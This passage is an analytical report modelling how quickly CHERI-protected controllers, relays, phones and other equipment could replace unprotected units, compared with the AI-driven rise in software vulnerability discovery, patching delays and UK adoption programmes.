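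## How many years until most fielded systems are protected?

If protected controllers and relays go on sale in volume in 2032, about half of all controllers and relays in use could be protected by 2045 to 2047, and nine tenths by the 2050s. If sales start in 2038 and manufacturers switch to protected models more slowly, both dates would be eight or nine years later. Owners replace phones and servers much sooner, but no large manufacturer has committed to making protected ones.

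These dates come from a simple model of how owners replace equipment. No one appears to have published a forecast of how much of the equipment in use CHERI will protect. DSIT's projections to 2035 cover the size of the industries that might buy CHERI, but not how much of their equipment would contain it.

### How the model works

The electricity company described earlier has 1,000 protective relays, keeps each one for exactly 20 years and replaces 50 a year. A relay counts as protected only if it has a capability processor and runs pure-capability code. Suppose protected relays go on sale, and their share of the company's purchases rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years.

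The company buys 500 relays in those ten years. On average half are protected, so it ends the period with 250 protected relays. After that, all 50 relays it buys each year are protected, so it has 500 protected relays after 15 years and 750 after 20.

By year 20, the company has removed every relay it owned when protected models first went on sale. The 250 unprotected relays still in use are ones it bought during the changeover, when it could already have chosen protected models. The company has 900 protected relays after 23.7 years and replaces the last unprotected one after 30 years.

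The general rule is that the units in use today are those installed during the last service life. The protected share of the installed base is therefore the average adoption share over that period. Let L be the service life, R the number of years adoption takes to rise from zero to all new units, and t the number of years since the first volume sale. If a(s) is the adoption share in year s, the protected share is:

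P(t) = (1/L) ∫ a(s) ds, from s = t − L to s = t

Before the first sale a(s) is zero, during the changeover it is s/R, and afterwards it is 1. This gives two formulas:

- Half of the units are protected after (L + R)/2 years.
- Nine tenths are protected after L + R − √(0.2LR) years.

The first formula follows from the relay example. During the changeover, the company buys as many unprotected relays as it would in R/2 years of buying only unprotected ones. From the end of the changeover until year L, the protected share is therefore (t − R/2)/L, which equals one half when t is (L + R)/2. The answer is the same if R is longer than L, although the steps are different.

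The second formula assumes that the only unprotected units left late in the process are those bought during the changeover. At time t, their share of the total is (L + R − t)²/(2LR), which falls to one tenth at the time given above. The formula works when R is between a fifth of L and five times L. If R is shorter than a fifth of L, nine tenths of the units are protected after 0.9L + R/2 years.

### Years after the first sale

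The table applies the formulas to the central service lives estimated earlier. The changeover times are assumptions, and each has a faster and a slower value.

| Equipment | Service life, L (years) | Changeover, R (years) | Half protected after (years) | Nine tenths protected after (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple connected devices | 6 | 6–10 | 6–8 | 9.3–12.5 |
| Phones | 5 | 4–8 | 4.5–6.5 | 7–10.2 |
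| Servers at large cloud companies | 6 | 6–10 | 6–8 | 9.3–12.5 |
| Smart meters | 15 | 8–12 | 11.5–13.5 | 18.1–21 |
| Industrial controllers | 15 | 10–15 | 12.5–15 | 19.5–23.3 |
| Digital protective relays | 20 | 10–15 | 15–17.5 | 23.7–27.3 |

The four-year figure for phones matches Apple's move to 64-bit apps, and the eight-year figure allows for cheaper Android models that get new processors later. The figures for controllers and relays are based on carmakers, which often took 10 to 15 years to move a safety feature from a few models to most of them. The ranges for the other three are guesses between those for phones and relays, because there is little evidence for them.

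Even if every new relay had the protection from the first day of sales (R = 0), half of the relays in use would still be unprotected after 10 years and a tenth after 18. For controllers with a 15-year life, the corresponding times are 7.5 and 13.5 years. Manufacturers can't reduce these times by switching to protected models faster, because the delay comes entirely from owners keeping equipment they already have.

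### Calendar dates

The next table adds the starting dates estimated earlier. Each range of years runs from the earliest start plus the faster changeover to the latest start plus the slower one. Smart meters had no starting date of their own, so the table uses the dates for industrial controllers. Years are rounded.

| Equipment | First volume sales | Half protected | Nine tenths protected |
|---|---|---|---|
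| Simple connected devices | 2028–2032 | 2034–2040 | 2037–2045 |
| Phones | 2032–2040 | 2037–2047 | 2039–2050 |
| Servers at large cloud companies | 2032–2040 | 2038–2048 | 2041–2053 |
| Smart meters | 2032–2038 | 2044–2052 | 2050–2059 |
| Industrial controllers | 2032–2038 | 2045–2053 | 2052–2061 |
| Digital protective relays | 2032–2038 | 2047–2056 | 2056–2065 |

All of these dates assume that every new unit will eventually be protected, which looks doubtful for phones. The British programme that paid for Morello expected Arm to put CHERI into a standard processor design and phone makers to adopt it. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), an assessment of the programme for the UK's research funding agency, concluded that this was "not likely in the medium term". The software work would be too expensive unless a major phone or software company asked for it. DSIT estimated that developing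 a processor of this class takes 200 to 300 engineer-years, so Arm is unlikely to start without a customer.

The early phone and server dates could therefore be met if a large manufacturer committed very soon, but they are not forecasts.

Any delay in first sales pushes back every later date by the same amount, and CHERI's schedule has slipped before. In July 2025, UKRI expected the first CHERI products at the end of that year or the beginning of 2026. At the end of 2026, SCI was still preparing to make its microcontroller in quantity.

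*CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes four British projects in defence, energy and national security that were due to start in April 2026. Each aims to take a product from prototype to a complete system tested in real conditions. One product is a device that isolates the displays of high-security workstations. The projects show some progress toward finished products, but four specialised products are a long way from volume sales, so they don't justify making the starting dates earlier.

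The smart meter dates could also be wrong because the model assumes steady purchases. Suppose the country in the earlier example installed its meters at an even rate between 2020 and 2025 and replaces each one after 15 years. If protected meters go on sale in 2032 and take eight years to account for all purchases, they will make up about 38% of purchases when replacement begins in 2035 and 100% when it ends in 2040.

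In that country, half of the meters would be protected by 2039, five years earlier than in the table. The share would then stay at 69% for a decade, because no more meters would be due for replacement until 2050. It would reach 90% in 2052, two years later than in the table.

### Testing the model on cars

Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) records show how safety features spread through American cars, which offers a way to check the model. Electronic stability control first appeared in the 1995 model year, and regulators required it on new cars from about the 2012 model year, so R is 17 years. Rear cameras took 16 years from their first model year to a mandate. Cars last about 18 years on average.

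The table compares HLDI's figures with two versions of the model. In one, every car lasts exactly 18 years. In the other, cars last 18 years on average, and each car has the same chance of being scrapped in any year, whatever its age.

| Feature and share of cars | Fixed life (years) | Random retirement (years) | HLDI (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control, half | 17.5 | 22 | 20 |
| Stability control, 95% | 30 | 63 | 39 |
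| Rear cameras, half | 17 | 21 | 19 |
| Rear cameras, 95% | 29 | 63 | 38 |

The fixed-life model's dates are only two or three years too early for half of the cars, but about nine years too early for 95%. Random retirement gives dates that are too late by a much larger margin, so fixed lives are the better approximation. However, HLDI's 95% dates are themselves forecasts.

Part of the error for stability control comes from assuming that adoption rises in a straight line. Under that assumption, the feature would have been on 53% of new cars nine years after its introduction, but HLDI's 2024 bulletin shows that it was standard on only 23% of new model lines and optional on another 14%. Carmakers made most of the switch in the second half of the period. If relay makers do the same, half of the relays will be protected two or three years later than in the table.

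An older HLDI study, reported in the American trade magazine Work Truck, shows the same slow start. Stability control took 16 years to reach a quarter of registered cars, and HLDI expected it to reach half in only four more. Side airbags spread faster, reaching a quarter in 10 years and half in 15. With an 18-year life, the formula would also give half in 15 years if the changeover took 12 years, which is within the range assumed here for controllers and relays.

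HLDI's record also suggests that this kind of method can be trusted a few years ahead. HLDI (2020) predicted that front automatic braking would spread from 8% of registered cars in 2019 to between 25% and 30% in 2024. The share had already reached 28% in 2023, so the forecast was good considering that the pandemic had disrupted car sales.

Forecasts of when the last few cars will get a feature have been less reliable. The study reported in Work Truck forecast that stability control would reach 95% of cars in 2029, 34 years after its introduction. HLDI's 2024 forecast puts that date five years later, in 2034. The dates given here for protecting 90% of relays and controllers are probably too early for similar reasons, perhaps by several years.

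Even HLDI's successful forecast had an advantage over a CHERI forecast, because automatic braking was already on the market and most large carmakers had promised to make it standard by 2022. The car data can be used to test the part of the model that deals with replacement, but not to predict when the first protected relay will go on sale.

### When some units last much longer than others

Equipment of the same kind varies in how long it lasts, and this variation affects the time to protect nine tenths of it much more than the time to protect half. Suppose every new controller is protected from now on. If all controllers last exactly 15 years, nine tenths are protected after 13.5 years. If their lives are spread evenly between 5 and 25 years, the average is still 15, but protecting nine tenths takes 17.3 years. The time to protect half barely changes, from 7.5 years to 7.7.

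In the extreme case, units are retired at random, regardless of age. Half are then protected after 0.69L years instead of 0.5L, and nine tenths after 2.3L instead of 0.9L. For relays with an average life of 20 years, protecting nine tenths would take 46 years instead of 18, even with immediate adoption. Real relays wear out, and most owners plan to replace them, so 46 years is too pessimistic. But a company that replaces relays only when they fail, and has a few that keep working for decades, could take closer to 46 years than 18.

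The average service life is also uncertain. For controllers, the earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 25 years. With a ten-year changeover, half of controllers would be protected after 10 to 17.5 years, and nine tenths after 15.5 to 27.9 years. A better survey of controller lives would therefore improve these forecasts more than refining the formula further.

Service lives can also lengthen while a new technology is spreading. The average age of American cars rose by about 10% in ten years, according to the National Safety Council. If relays lasted 22 years instead of 20, protecting half of them would take one year longer, and protecting 90% would take almost two years longer.

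For phones, service life matters less than whether anyone starts selling them with capability hardware. DSIT cites figures showing that 38% of British users change phones every two years and 31% every three. If phones left use after three years instead of five, the time from the first sale until half were protected would be only one year shorter. The possible dates for that first sale span eight years.

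The protected share rises faster when the installed base is growing, because more of the equipment is new. If a company installs 3% more relays each year than the year before, and all new ones are protected, half of its relays are protected after 8.5 years instead of 10. The old relays are not retired any sooner, so a direct count tracks them better than the percentage does.

### If some buyers never switch

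The model's most optimistic assumption may be that adoption reaches 100%. If it levels off at 40% of new units, the protected share of the installed base can never rise above 40%. This could happen if defence and energy companies buy protected controllers while most factories keep buying cheaper ones.

The share of phones that are protected could also level off, because a few companies control the main operating systems. DSIT estimated that persuading any two of Microsoft, Apple and Google would give CHERI access to about 60% of the market. If adoption rose to 60% over four years and stayed there, half of all phones would be protected after 6.4 years instead of 4.5, and the share would never reach nine tenths. If only Apple, which makes roughly 20% to 24% of phones in use, adopted CHERI, most phones would remain unprotected indefinitely.

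Even a small share of old-model replacements causes a long delay at the end. If one in ten relay replacements is always an old model from a storeroom or the second-hand market, adoption stops at 90%. With a ten-year changeover, the company then needs 30 years to protect 90% of its relays, because it must first replace every relay it bought during the changeover. Without the old spares, it would need 23.7 years.

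A CHERI controller that still runs a legacy binary gives no more protection than an old spare. Cars show how much the gap between available and actual protection can matter. When HLDI stopped assuming that every buyer had chosen an optional feature, it forecast that each feature would reach half of all cars one to five years later than it had previously estimated.

### Protected units and protected sites

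A power station or waterworks has many controllers, and an attacker may need only one. The share of protected controllers can therefore be much higher than the share of protected sites.

If 90% of all controllers are protected, and each one's chance of being protected is independent of the others, a water treatment works with ten controllers that an attacker could reach has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of having all ten protected. The chance is 73% for a site with three exposed controllers and 4% for one with 30.

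With a 15-year service life and a ten-year changeover, half of all controllers are protected after 12.5 years. But it takes 20.5 years to fully protect half of the sites with ten exposed controllers, because that requires about 93% of all controllers to be protected. If sales start in 2032, half of the controllers will be protected by about 2045 and half of those sites by about 2053.

The calculation underestimates how many sites are protected if operators replace their controllers together. A plant refitted during one shutdown will tend to have either all new controllers or all old ones. If every plant were refitted this way, 90% of sites would be fully protected when 90% of controllers were. The real share should fall between 35% and 90%. If operators refit half of the sites all at once and replace controllers one by one at the other half, it is about 62%.

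Buying every part of a system at once doesn't always solve the problem. A modern car has more than 125 electronic control units, according to DSIT. They are all new when the car is sold, but they come from many suppliers, and each supplier may switch to CHERI in a different year. If 99% of control units were protected, each independently of the others, only 28% of cars with 125 units would have every unit protected.

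An operator that wants to rely on CHERI for a whole site has to find and replace the last few old devices, which the ordinary replacement cycle is slow to reach. A site with one unprotected controller may still be hard to attack. The controller might have no flaw that anyone has found, or it might run a ventilation fan that hardly matters. An attacker who takes over the controller may also be unable to reach the rest of the site.

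### Which units matter most

Counting units gives an internet-connected gateway the same weight as a relay deep inside a substation. Weighting each device by how likely an attack is to arrive through it may be more useful.

Suppose an electricity company has 50 gateways that connect its substations to outside networks, and 950 relays behind them. The gateways last 6 years, and new sales take 6 years to switch entirely to protected versions. The relays last 20 years, and their sales take 10 years to switch. If protected versions of both go on sale at the same time, 90% of the gateways but only 22% of the relays are protected 9.3 years later.

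At this point, 25% of the company's devices are protected. If nine tenths of attacks arrive through the gateways, weighting devices by their share of attacks raises the figure to 83%. The company could therefore get much of the benefit from CHERI nearly six years before half of its relays are protected, and about 14 years before nine tenths are.

This kind of weighting is easier in some industries than others. Telecoms companies know which parts of their networks perform safety-critical functions, and DSIT found that they could benefit from CHERI there without using it everywhere. It also found that some other industries don't understand their own equipment as clearly.

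The weighted share can also be lower than the simple count, for example if remote pumping stations are both the most exposed sites and the last ones that engineers visit. And if the gateways become hard to break into, attackers will turn more to stolen passwords, maintenance laptops or whatever old equipment remains, so weights based on past attacks will overstate how well the company is protected.

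For some kinds of attack, a plain count of unprotected devices is the right measure. DSIT describes a possible system in which the British electricity grid would briefly turn down freezers and draw on home batteries when demand is high. An attacker who controlled enough of these devices could switch them all on or off at once and disturb the grid. A million unprotected freezers would matter even if they were only a tenth of the total.

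## How does that compare with the period in which AI makes flaws cheap to find?

AI has already made software flaws much cheaper to find, but controllers and relays protected by CHERI are unlikely to go on sale in volume before 2032. CHERI will therefore reach nearly every kind of equipment too late for the current surge of discoveries. It could still block attacks that use flaws found later, and it would help most in devices that rarely get updates.

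The discovery window is the period in which people find flaws faster than vendors and owners fix, isolate or replace the affected systems. It opens when flaws become easy to find, and it closes when few remain, when repairs speed up, or when owners disconnect or replace the equipment.

The same flaw can leave different products exposed for very different lengths of time. Suppose a browser and a protective relay contain the same faulty library, and an AI model finds the flaw. If the browser updates itself within two weeks, its users end up safer than before. If nobody ever updates the relay, it stays exposed for the rest of its service life, and attackers are now more likely to know about the flaw.

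### How many flaws people are finding

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also gives a count of 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU, which recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI.

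Most of the increase came late in the year. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that the US national database held 45,207 flaws from 2026 by 27 July. More than half of the year's total therefore seems to have appeared after that date. In February, FIRST (2026), an international association of security teams, published a median forecast of 59,427 for the full year.

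Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, after nearly 1,000 in September, and credits language models for the volume. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, compares this with 2020, the previous record year, when the company fixed 1,261 in twelve months. Windows users install all of a month's fixes as one update, but more fixes give companies more changes to test at once.

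These figures count published flaws, most of which never feature in a known attack. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at about 1.4% and says it has stayed steady. At a steady share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of published flaws doubles.

Direct counts of exploited flaws have grown more slowly than disclosures. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, a yearly pace about two-thirds higher than the 127 it counted in all of 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and describes that number as steady. These counts miss attacks that nobody noticed, which may be a particular problem for industrial equipment because its owners often monitor it less closely.

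### What it costs to find a flaw

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built automated systems to search open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Some tasks also involved writing fixes, so that average is only a rough guide to the cost of finding one flaw.

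In April 2026, Anthropic reported running its Mythos Preview model about a thousand times on a harder target, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful security work. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If there were 40 findings, each cost less than $500.

These costs are probably falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $500 finding would cost $38 after one year and $3 after two. But the cost of security audits may not fall as fast as the cost of benchmark scores, and searchers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the next flaw in the same program may cost more than the last.

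People also have to check what the models find. If a model costs $500 to run per finding, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs four hours to confirm it, the total is $900. A 13-fold fall in the cost of running the model would cut that only to $438. Defenders have to pay to check every report, while an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works.

AI companies restrict access to their strongest models, which gives defenders a short head start. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that models anyone can download trail the best ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. A company that patches within three months can use that time, but a refinery that waits years for its next shutdown can't.

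### Repair is slower than discovery

Through Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models. The company also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. Its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws as of 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). By then, Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had released fixes for 629.

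VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity gives a much lower number of fixes. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that the company had reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to the ledger's status labels. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, but only 217 were labelled "fixed". The figure of 629 is the better measure of repair, and it is still only 12% of the flaws reported.

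The backlog is growing. On 22 May the same dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the number of reported flaws without a fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to fix those, even if Anthropic reported no more.

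The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong or describe flaws that someone else has already reported. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. He still had to read all of them, so poor reports slow down the repair of serious flaws.

Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. Checking reports carefully before sending them still seems to help. Cornelißen's small AI search project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and their maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

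Companies can move much faster when they control both the code and the machines. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These may include many minor problems, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 629. But Anthropic didn't have to persuade hundreds of volunteers to review its reports or wait for customers to install an update.

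A maintainer's fix has to go through several more steps before it protects an owner's equipment. Anthropic's dashboard includes open62541, an open-source library for OPC UA, a protocol industrial machines use to exchange data. After the library's maintainers fix a flaw, a controller maker has to put the new version into its own software, test it and release an update. The plant's engineers then have to test that update and find a time to install it.

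### How soon attackers use a published flaw

Published estimates of the time from disclosure to attack range from three days to eight months, mostly because researchers measure different sets of flaws.

The security company Rapid7 reports an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. It found that 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure. The sample was only 43 flaws, according to Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. The average is probably a median, since a mean of three days would be hard to reach if 29% took more than a week.

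VulnCheck reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, found a median of 242 days for 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The gap was more than a year for 45% of them. The true median is probably lower, because CISA started the catalogue only in 2021 and flaws published long before then automatically have long gaps.

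For ordinary company computers, the short delays matter most. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch others. Its data came from February 2026, before the largest increases in disclosures. If attacks begin on day 3 and half of the affected systems are still unpatched on day 87, most targets remain vulnerable for about twelve weeks after attacks begin.

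Long delays between a flaw's publication and its exploitation also matter for equipment that never gets updates. An owner who patches within three months avoids most attacks that begin a year after publication, but an unpatched controller remains exposed to all of them, and each newly published flaw adds to that exposure.

AI hasn't yet caused a surge in attacks to match the surge in discovered flaws. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek says the explosion in discovery is real, but an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described attackers using AI. VulnCheck credits 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on two of them (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

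This evidence covers less than a year, so it can't rule out a later rise. Google's researchers suspect that attackers find AI more useful for exploiting flaws that vendors have already disclosed than for finding new ones. If so, owners who can't install the fixes are most at risk.

### Patching operational technology

The largest public measurement of patching in industrial equipment is almost ten years old. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 devices reachable from the internet and found that fewer than 30% moved to a fixed version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure.

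If owners kept patching at a constant rate, half of the devices would still be vulnerable after about 117 days. The real delay could be much longer, because some owners never patch. Owners of devices inside a plant may be more careful about security than owners of devices on the open internet, but they may also see less need to hurry.

Disclosure deadlines are getting shorter at the same time. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, and 45 days to fix other flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that other people are now more likely to find the same flaw, so it is less likely to stay secret for three months. The company acknowledges that makers of critical infrastructure can't always meet these deadlines and will agree a separate timetable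 with them.

Anthropic will wait 30 days after a fix comes out before sharing full technical details. At the rate Wang and colleagues measured, only about 16% of industrial devices would have the fix by then. Keeping the details private for longer wouldn't necessarily help, because someone else might already have found the flaw.

Many operators install updates only during planned maintenance. Suppose an electricity company updates its relays every four years, and each update fixes every known flaw. A newly found flaw then stays open for two years on average. If people find two flaws a year in the relay's software, it has an average of four known, unfixed flaws:

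known unfixed flaws = flaws found per year × average years until the fix

If AI raises the number of flaws found to ten a year, the average rises to 20. The company would have to update its relays about every ten months to bring the average back to four. The company may not be able to take lines out of service that often, and the relay maker may not produce updates that quickly.

### Do people run out of flaws to find?

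A program contains a finite number of flaws at any moment, so faster discovery could eventually exhaust them. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated that flaws in large open-source projects survive for about four years on average before someone fixes them. The average was about two years in Chromium and seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which a remaining flaw has the same chance of being found each year, however old it is.

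As a rough sketch of what AI might do, suppose a program starts with 100 flaws, nobody adds new ones, and AI cuts the average time to discovery from four years to one.

| Average time to discovery | Found in year 1 | Found in year 2 | Found in year 3 | Left after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 22 | 17 | 13 | 47 |
| 1 year | 63 | 23 | 9 | 5 |

Discoveries of flaws nearly triple in the first year, but by the third year they are lower than they would have been without AI. If maintainers can clear the first year's backlog, the period ends within a few years.

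Real programs are less tidy than this because developers keep adding code. Android shows how much new code matters. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's flaws in 2019, before Google's move to Rust brought the share down. Developers left most of the old C and C++ code in place and kept fixing the flaws they found in it. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall only because other types became more common.

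Browser makers have probably used AI auditing more heavily than anyone else, and the number of flaws published in their products is still rising. According to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026), published flaws were up by 563% for Chrome and 157% for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, by mid-May 2026. That April, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in a single Firefox release. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22 when it audited the browser a few months before.

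Mozilla argued in April that flaws are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. The jump from 22 to 271 flaws supports this only in part, because it suggests that a better model can find many flaws that an older one missed. A clean result from today's model may therefore mean little when the next one comes out. Mozilla's argument would look well supported only if several audits with successively better models found fewer and fewer flaws.

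Overlap between searchers would also be useful evidence of how many flaws remain. If two independent audits each find 100 flaws in a program and 50 are the same, the program probably contains about 200 flaws that such audits can find (100 × 100 ÷ 50). If only five are the same, the estimate is 2,000. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Some of that increase probably reflects a catch-up in record-keeping, so it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

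Industrial software may have more flaws left to find. Fewer outsiders can read its source code, and its developers may have changed it little since the 1990s. Code becomes safer with age only if people keep looking for its flaws and fixing them. In 2026, security researchers reported a 32-year-old flaw in a version of telnet, a remote-login program that still runs on some embedded devices.

Finding flaws also ends the period of danger only for software that gets updates. In the example with 100 flaws, people have found 95 after three years. An updated program, such as a browser, then contains only five of the original flaws. A device that nobody updates, such as an old controller, still contains all 100, and attackers could know about 95 of them.

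### CHERI against the AI Cyber Challenge's nginx flaws

CHERI would help during this period because it can stop attacks on flaws that nobody has found or fixed. A developer who writes as roundofthree tested this on a version of nginx, a widely used web server, in which the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had planted flaws.

The developer rebuilt nginx as pure-capability code and ran it on a Morello board with CheriBSD. The organisers had released 14 of the flaws, each with an input that triggers it. CHERI mitigated 13. The other was in code that runs only on Linux, so it couldn't be tested on CheriBSD, though roundofthree expects CHERI would have stopped it too.

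| Type of flaw | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 7 | The processor stopped nginx at once |
| Use of an empty pointer | 2 | The processor stopped nginx at once, but attackers could probably do little with these flaws anyway |
| Use or repeated release of freed memory | 4 | CHERI mitigated the flaw, but nginx didn't always stop at once |
| Access outside an object's bounds, in Linux-only code | 1 | Not testable on CheriBSD |

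Temporal safety is limited because a program can still read freed memory until CheriBSD cancels the old pointers to it. In one of the freed-memory cases, roundofthree found that this could leak privileged information, although CHERI blocked the more serious consequences.

During the tests, CHERI also stopped nginx when it hit two overflows that weren't on the organisers' list. An owner normally has to wait for someone to find and fix such flaws, but the CHERI machine had already blocked them.

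Thirteen out of 14 is too high an estimate for software in general, because the organisers planted mostly memory-safety flaws. The developer also works on CheriBSD and had to adjust nginx's own memory allocator by hand. Without that change, CHERI would have protected large regions of memory instead of individual objects. A company that only recompiled its software might get weaker results.

Anthropic's dashboard better shows what AI finds in practice. Of the 95 CVE records it listed on 2 November, 65 (68%) were out-of-bounds accesses or uses of freed memory. If CHERI reliably stopped two-thirds of those 65, as Microsoft's team estimated for its own memory-safety flaws, it would block about 46% of all the flaws listed. Much of the listed software is open-source C code, so the share would be lower for web applications and perhaps similar for routers and controllers.

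### The two timescales side by side

The end of the discovery window is even harder to date than the spread of CHERI. A simple assumption is that by 2030, vendors will have searched their current software thoroughly with AI and fixed most of the flaws they found. Cloud companies and phone makers could deliver these fixes as updates to equipment already in use. For other equipment, the table is based on the worst case, in which owners never install updates and get the better software only when they buy a new unit.

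By the replacement model used for CHERI, half of those units then have the searched software half a service life after 2030.

| Equipment | How the searched software arrives | Half of units have it | Half protected by CHERI | CHERI later by (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers at large cloud companies | Updates | About 2030 | 2038–2048 | 8–18 |
| Phones | Updates | About 2030 | 2037–2047 | 7–17 |
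| Simple connected devices | Replacement | 2033 | 2034–2040 | 1–7 |
| Smart meters | Replacement | About 2038 | 2044–2052 | 6–14 |
| Industrial controllers | Replacement | About 2038 | 2045–2053 | 7–15 |
| Digital protective relays | Replacement | 2040 | 2047–2056 | 7–16 |

CHERI comes later in every row because vendors can improve their software without waiting for a new chip. The gap is smallest for simple connected devices, where CHERI microcontrollers are closest to sale and owners replace equipment fairly quickly. Many of these devices also get few updates, so CHERI is more likely to help there during the window than anywhere else.

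The 2030 date is a guess. If vendors need until 2035, the first set of dates would be five years later, and CHERI could reach half of connected devices before software that AI has searched for flaws does. Owners who install updates would get the improved software sooner than the table suggests. Smart meters could benefit a lot, because many utilities can update them remotely.

Software that AI has already searched will also still contain flaws. If each new generation of models finds hundreds more, as happened with Firefox, owners who can't update will face a new backlog every year or two. CHERI would be worth having even in the 2050s in that case, because it can block many of those flaws without an update. If successive audits find almost nothing, the problem CHERI protects against will already be much smaller, at least in newer equipment.

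The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has taken the public position that "we have time, but not limitless". The quote is from *CHERI: quantifying the value of a strategic imperative*, the slides for a talk that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, gave on 31 March 2026. The slides don't give a number of years, and the talk took place a week before Anthropic launched Glasswing and before most of the year's rise in disclosures.

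AI-driven attacks have not surged so far, which is consistent with there being some time to protect systems. This argument is most convincing for cloud servers and phones, whose makers can send out fixes within days or weeks. It is weaker for relays, because owners keep the ones they buy for much longer. An electricity company that buys ordinary relays in 2031, a year before protected ones could go on sale, will probably still be using many of them in 2051.

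## Can replacement be speeded up?

Governments could use purchasing rules to get relays and controllers protected a year or two sooner. They could protect the last of these devices ten years or more sooner by ordering owners to remove old equipment. Neither measure can work until protected models are on sale in quantity. For now, governments can do more by helping chipmakers find customers and by getting products ready before owners are next due to buy.

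### The British deployment programme

In 2025 DSIT started a programme to put CHERI into equipment of national importance. According to the tender notice for the first stage, *Adoption of Cheri Technology II* (DSIT, 2025), private companies invest too little in memory safety, and the progress already made on CHERI could become outdated if nobody acts. PA Consulting won the work.

Ravishankar, who works on the programme at PA, says the team chose its projects by first assessing seven sectors for memory-safety risk, national importance and timing. It then listed 25 high-risk subsystems, cut that list to six near-term uses, and wrote detailed plans for four. More than 30 organisations took part, and the team collected 15 signed letters of support.

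One of the four products is the display-isolation device mentioned earlier. Another is a small module that protects the processing of satellite position and time signals. The two energy projects are a controller that adjusts electricity demand in homes, and an upgrade to Reclose2, a device that restores power after faults on local networks. The upgrade would let engineers use Reclose2 for wider remote control of the network, but would also make the device more attractive to attackers.

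The projects are due to run until March 2030. No results from them seem to be public yet, and it isn't clear whether all four started on time. The most visible progress is in bringing companies together. In March 2026 PA Consulting and DSIT launched the CHERI Adoption Collective, which companies can join without committing to buy anything. Its members include BT, National Grid and the energy company SSE, along with the chip suppliers Codasip, EnSilica and SCI (PA Consulting, 2026).

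The group is meant to solve what Ravishankar and Thompson, in *Unlocking a new era of cyber resilience and growth*, describe as a structural problem, in which each company makes a sensible decision on its own but none can change the market alone. For example, if five electricity companies each wanted 2,000 protected controllers, a chipmaker might turn down the separate orders but accept a combined order for 10,000. Ravishankar reports that suppliers respond strongly to such combined demand, though PA is paid to create it.

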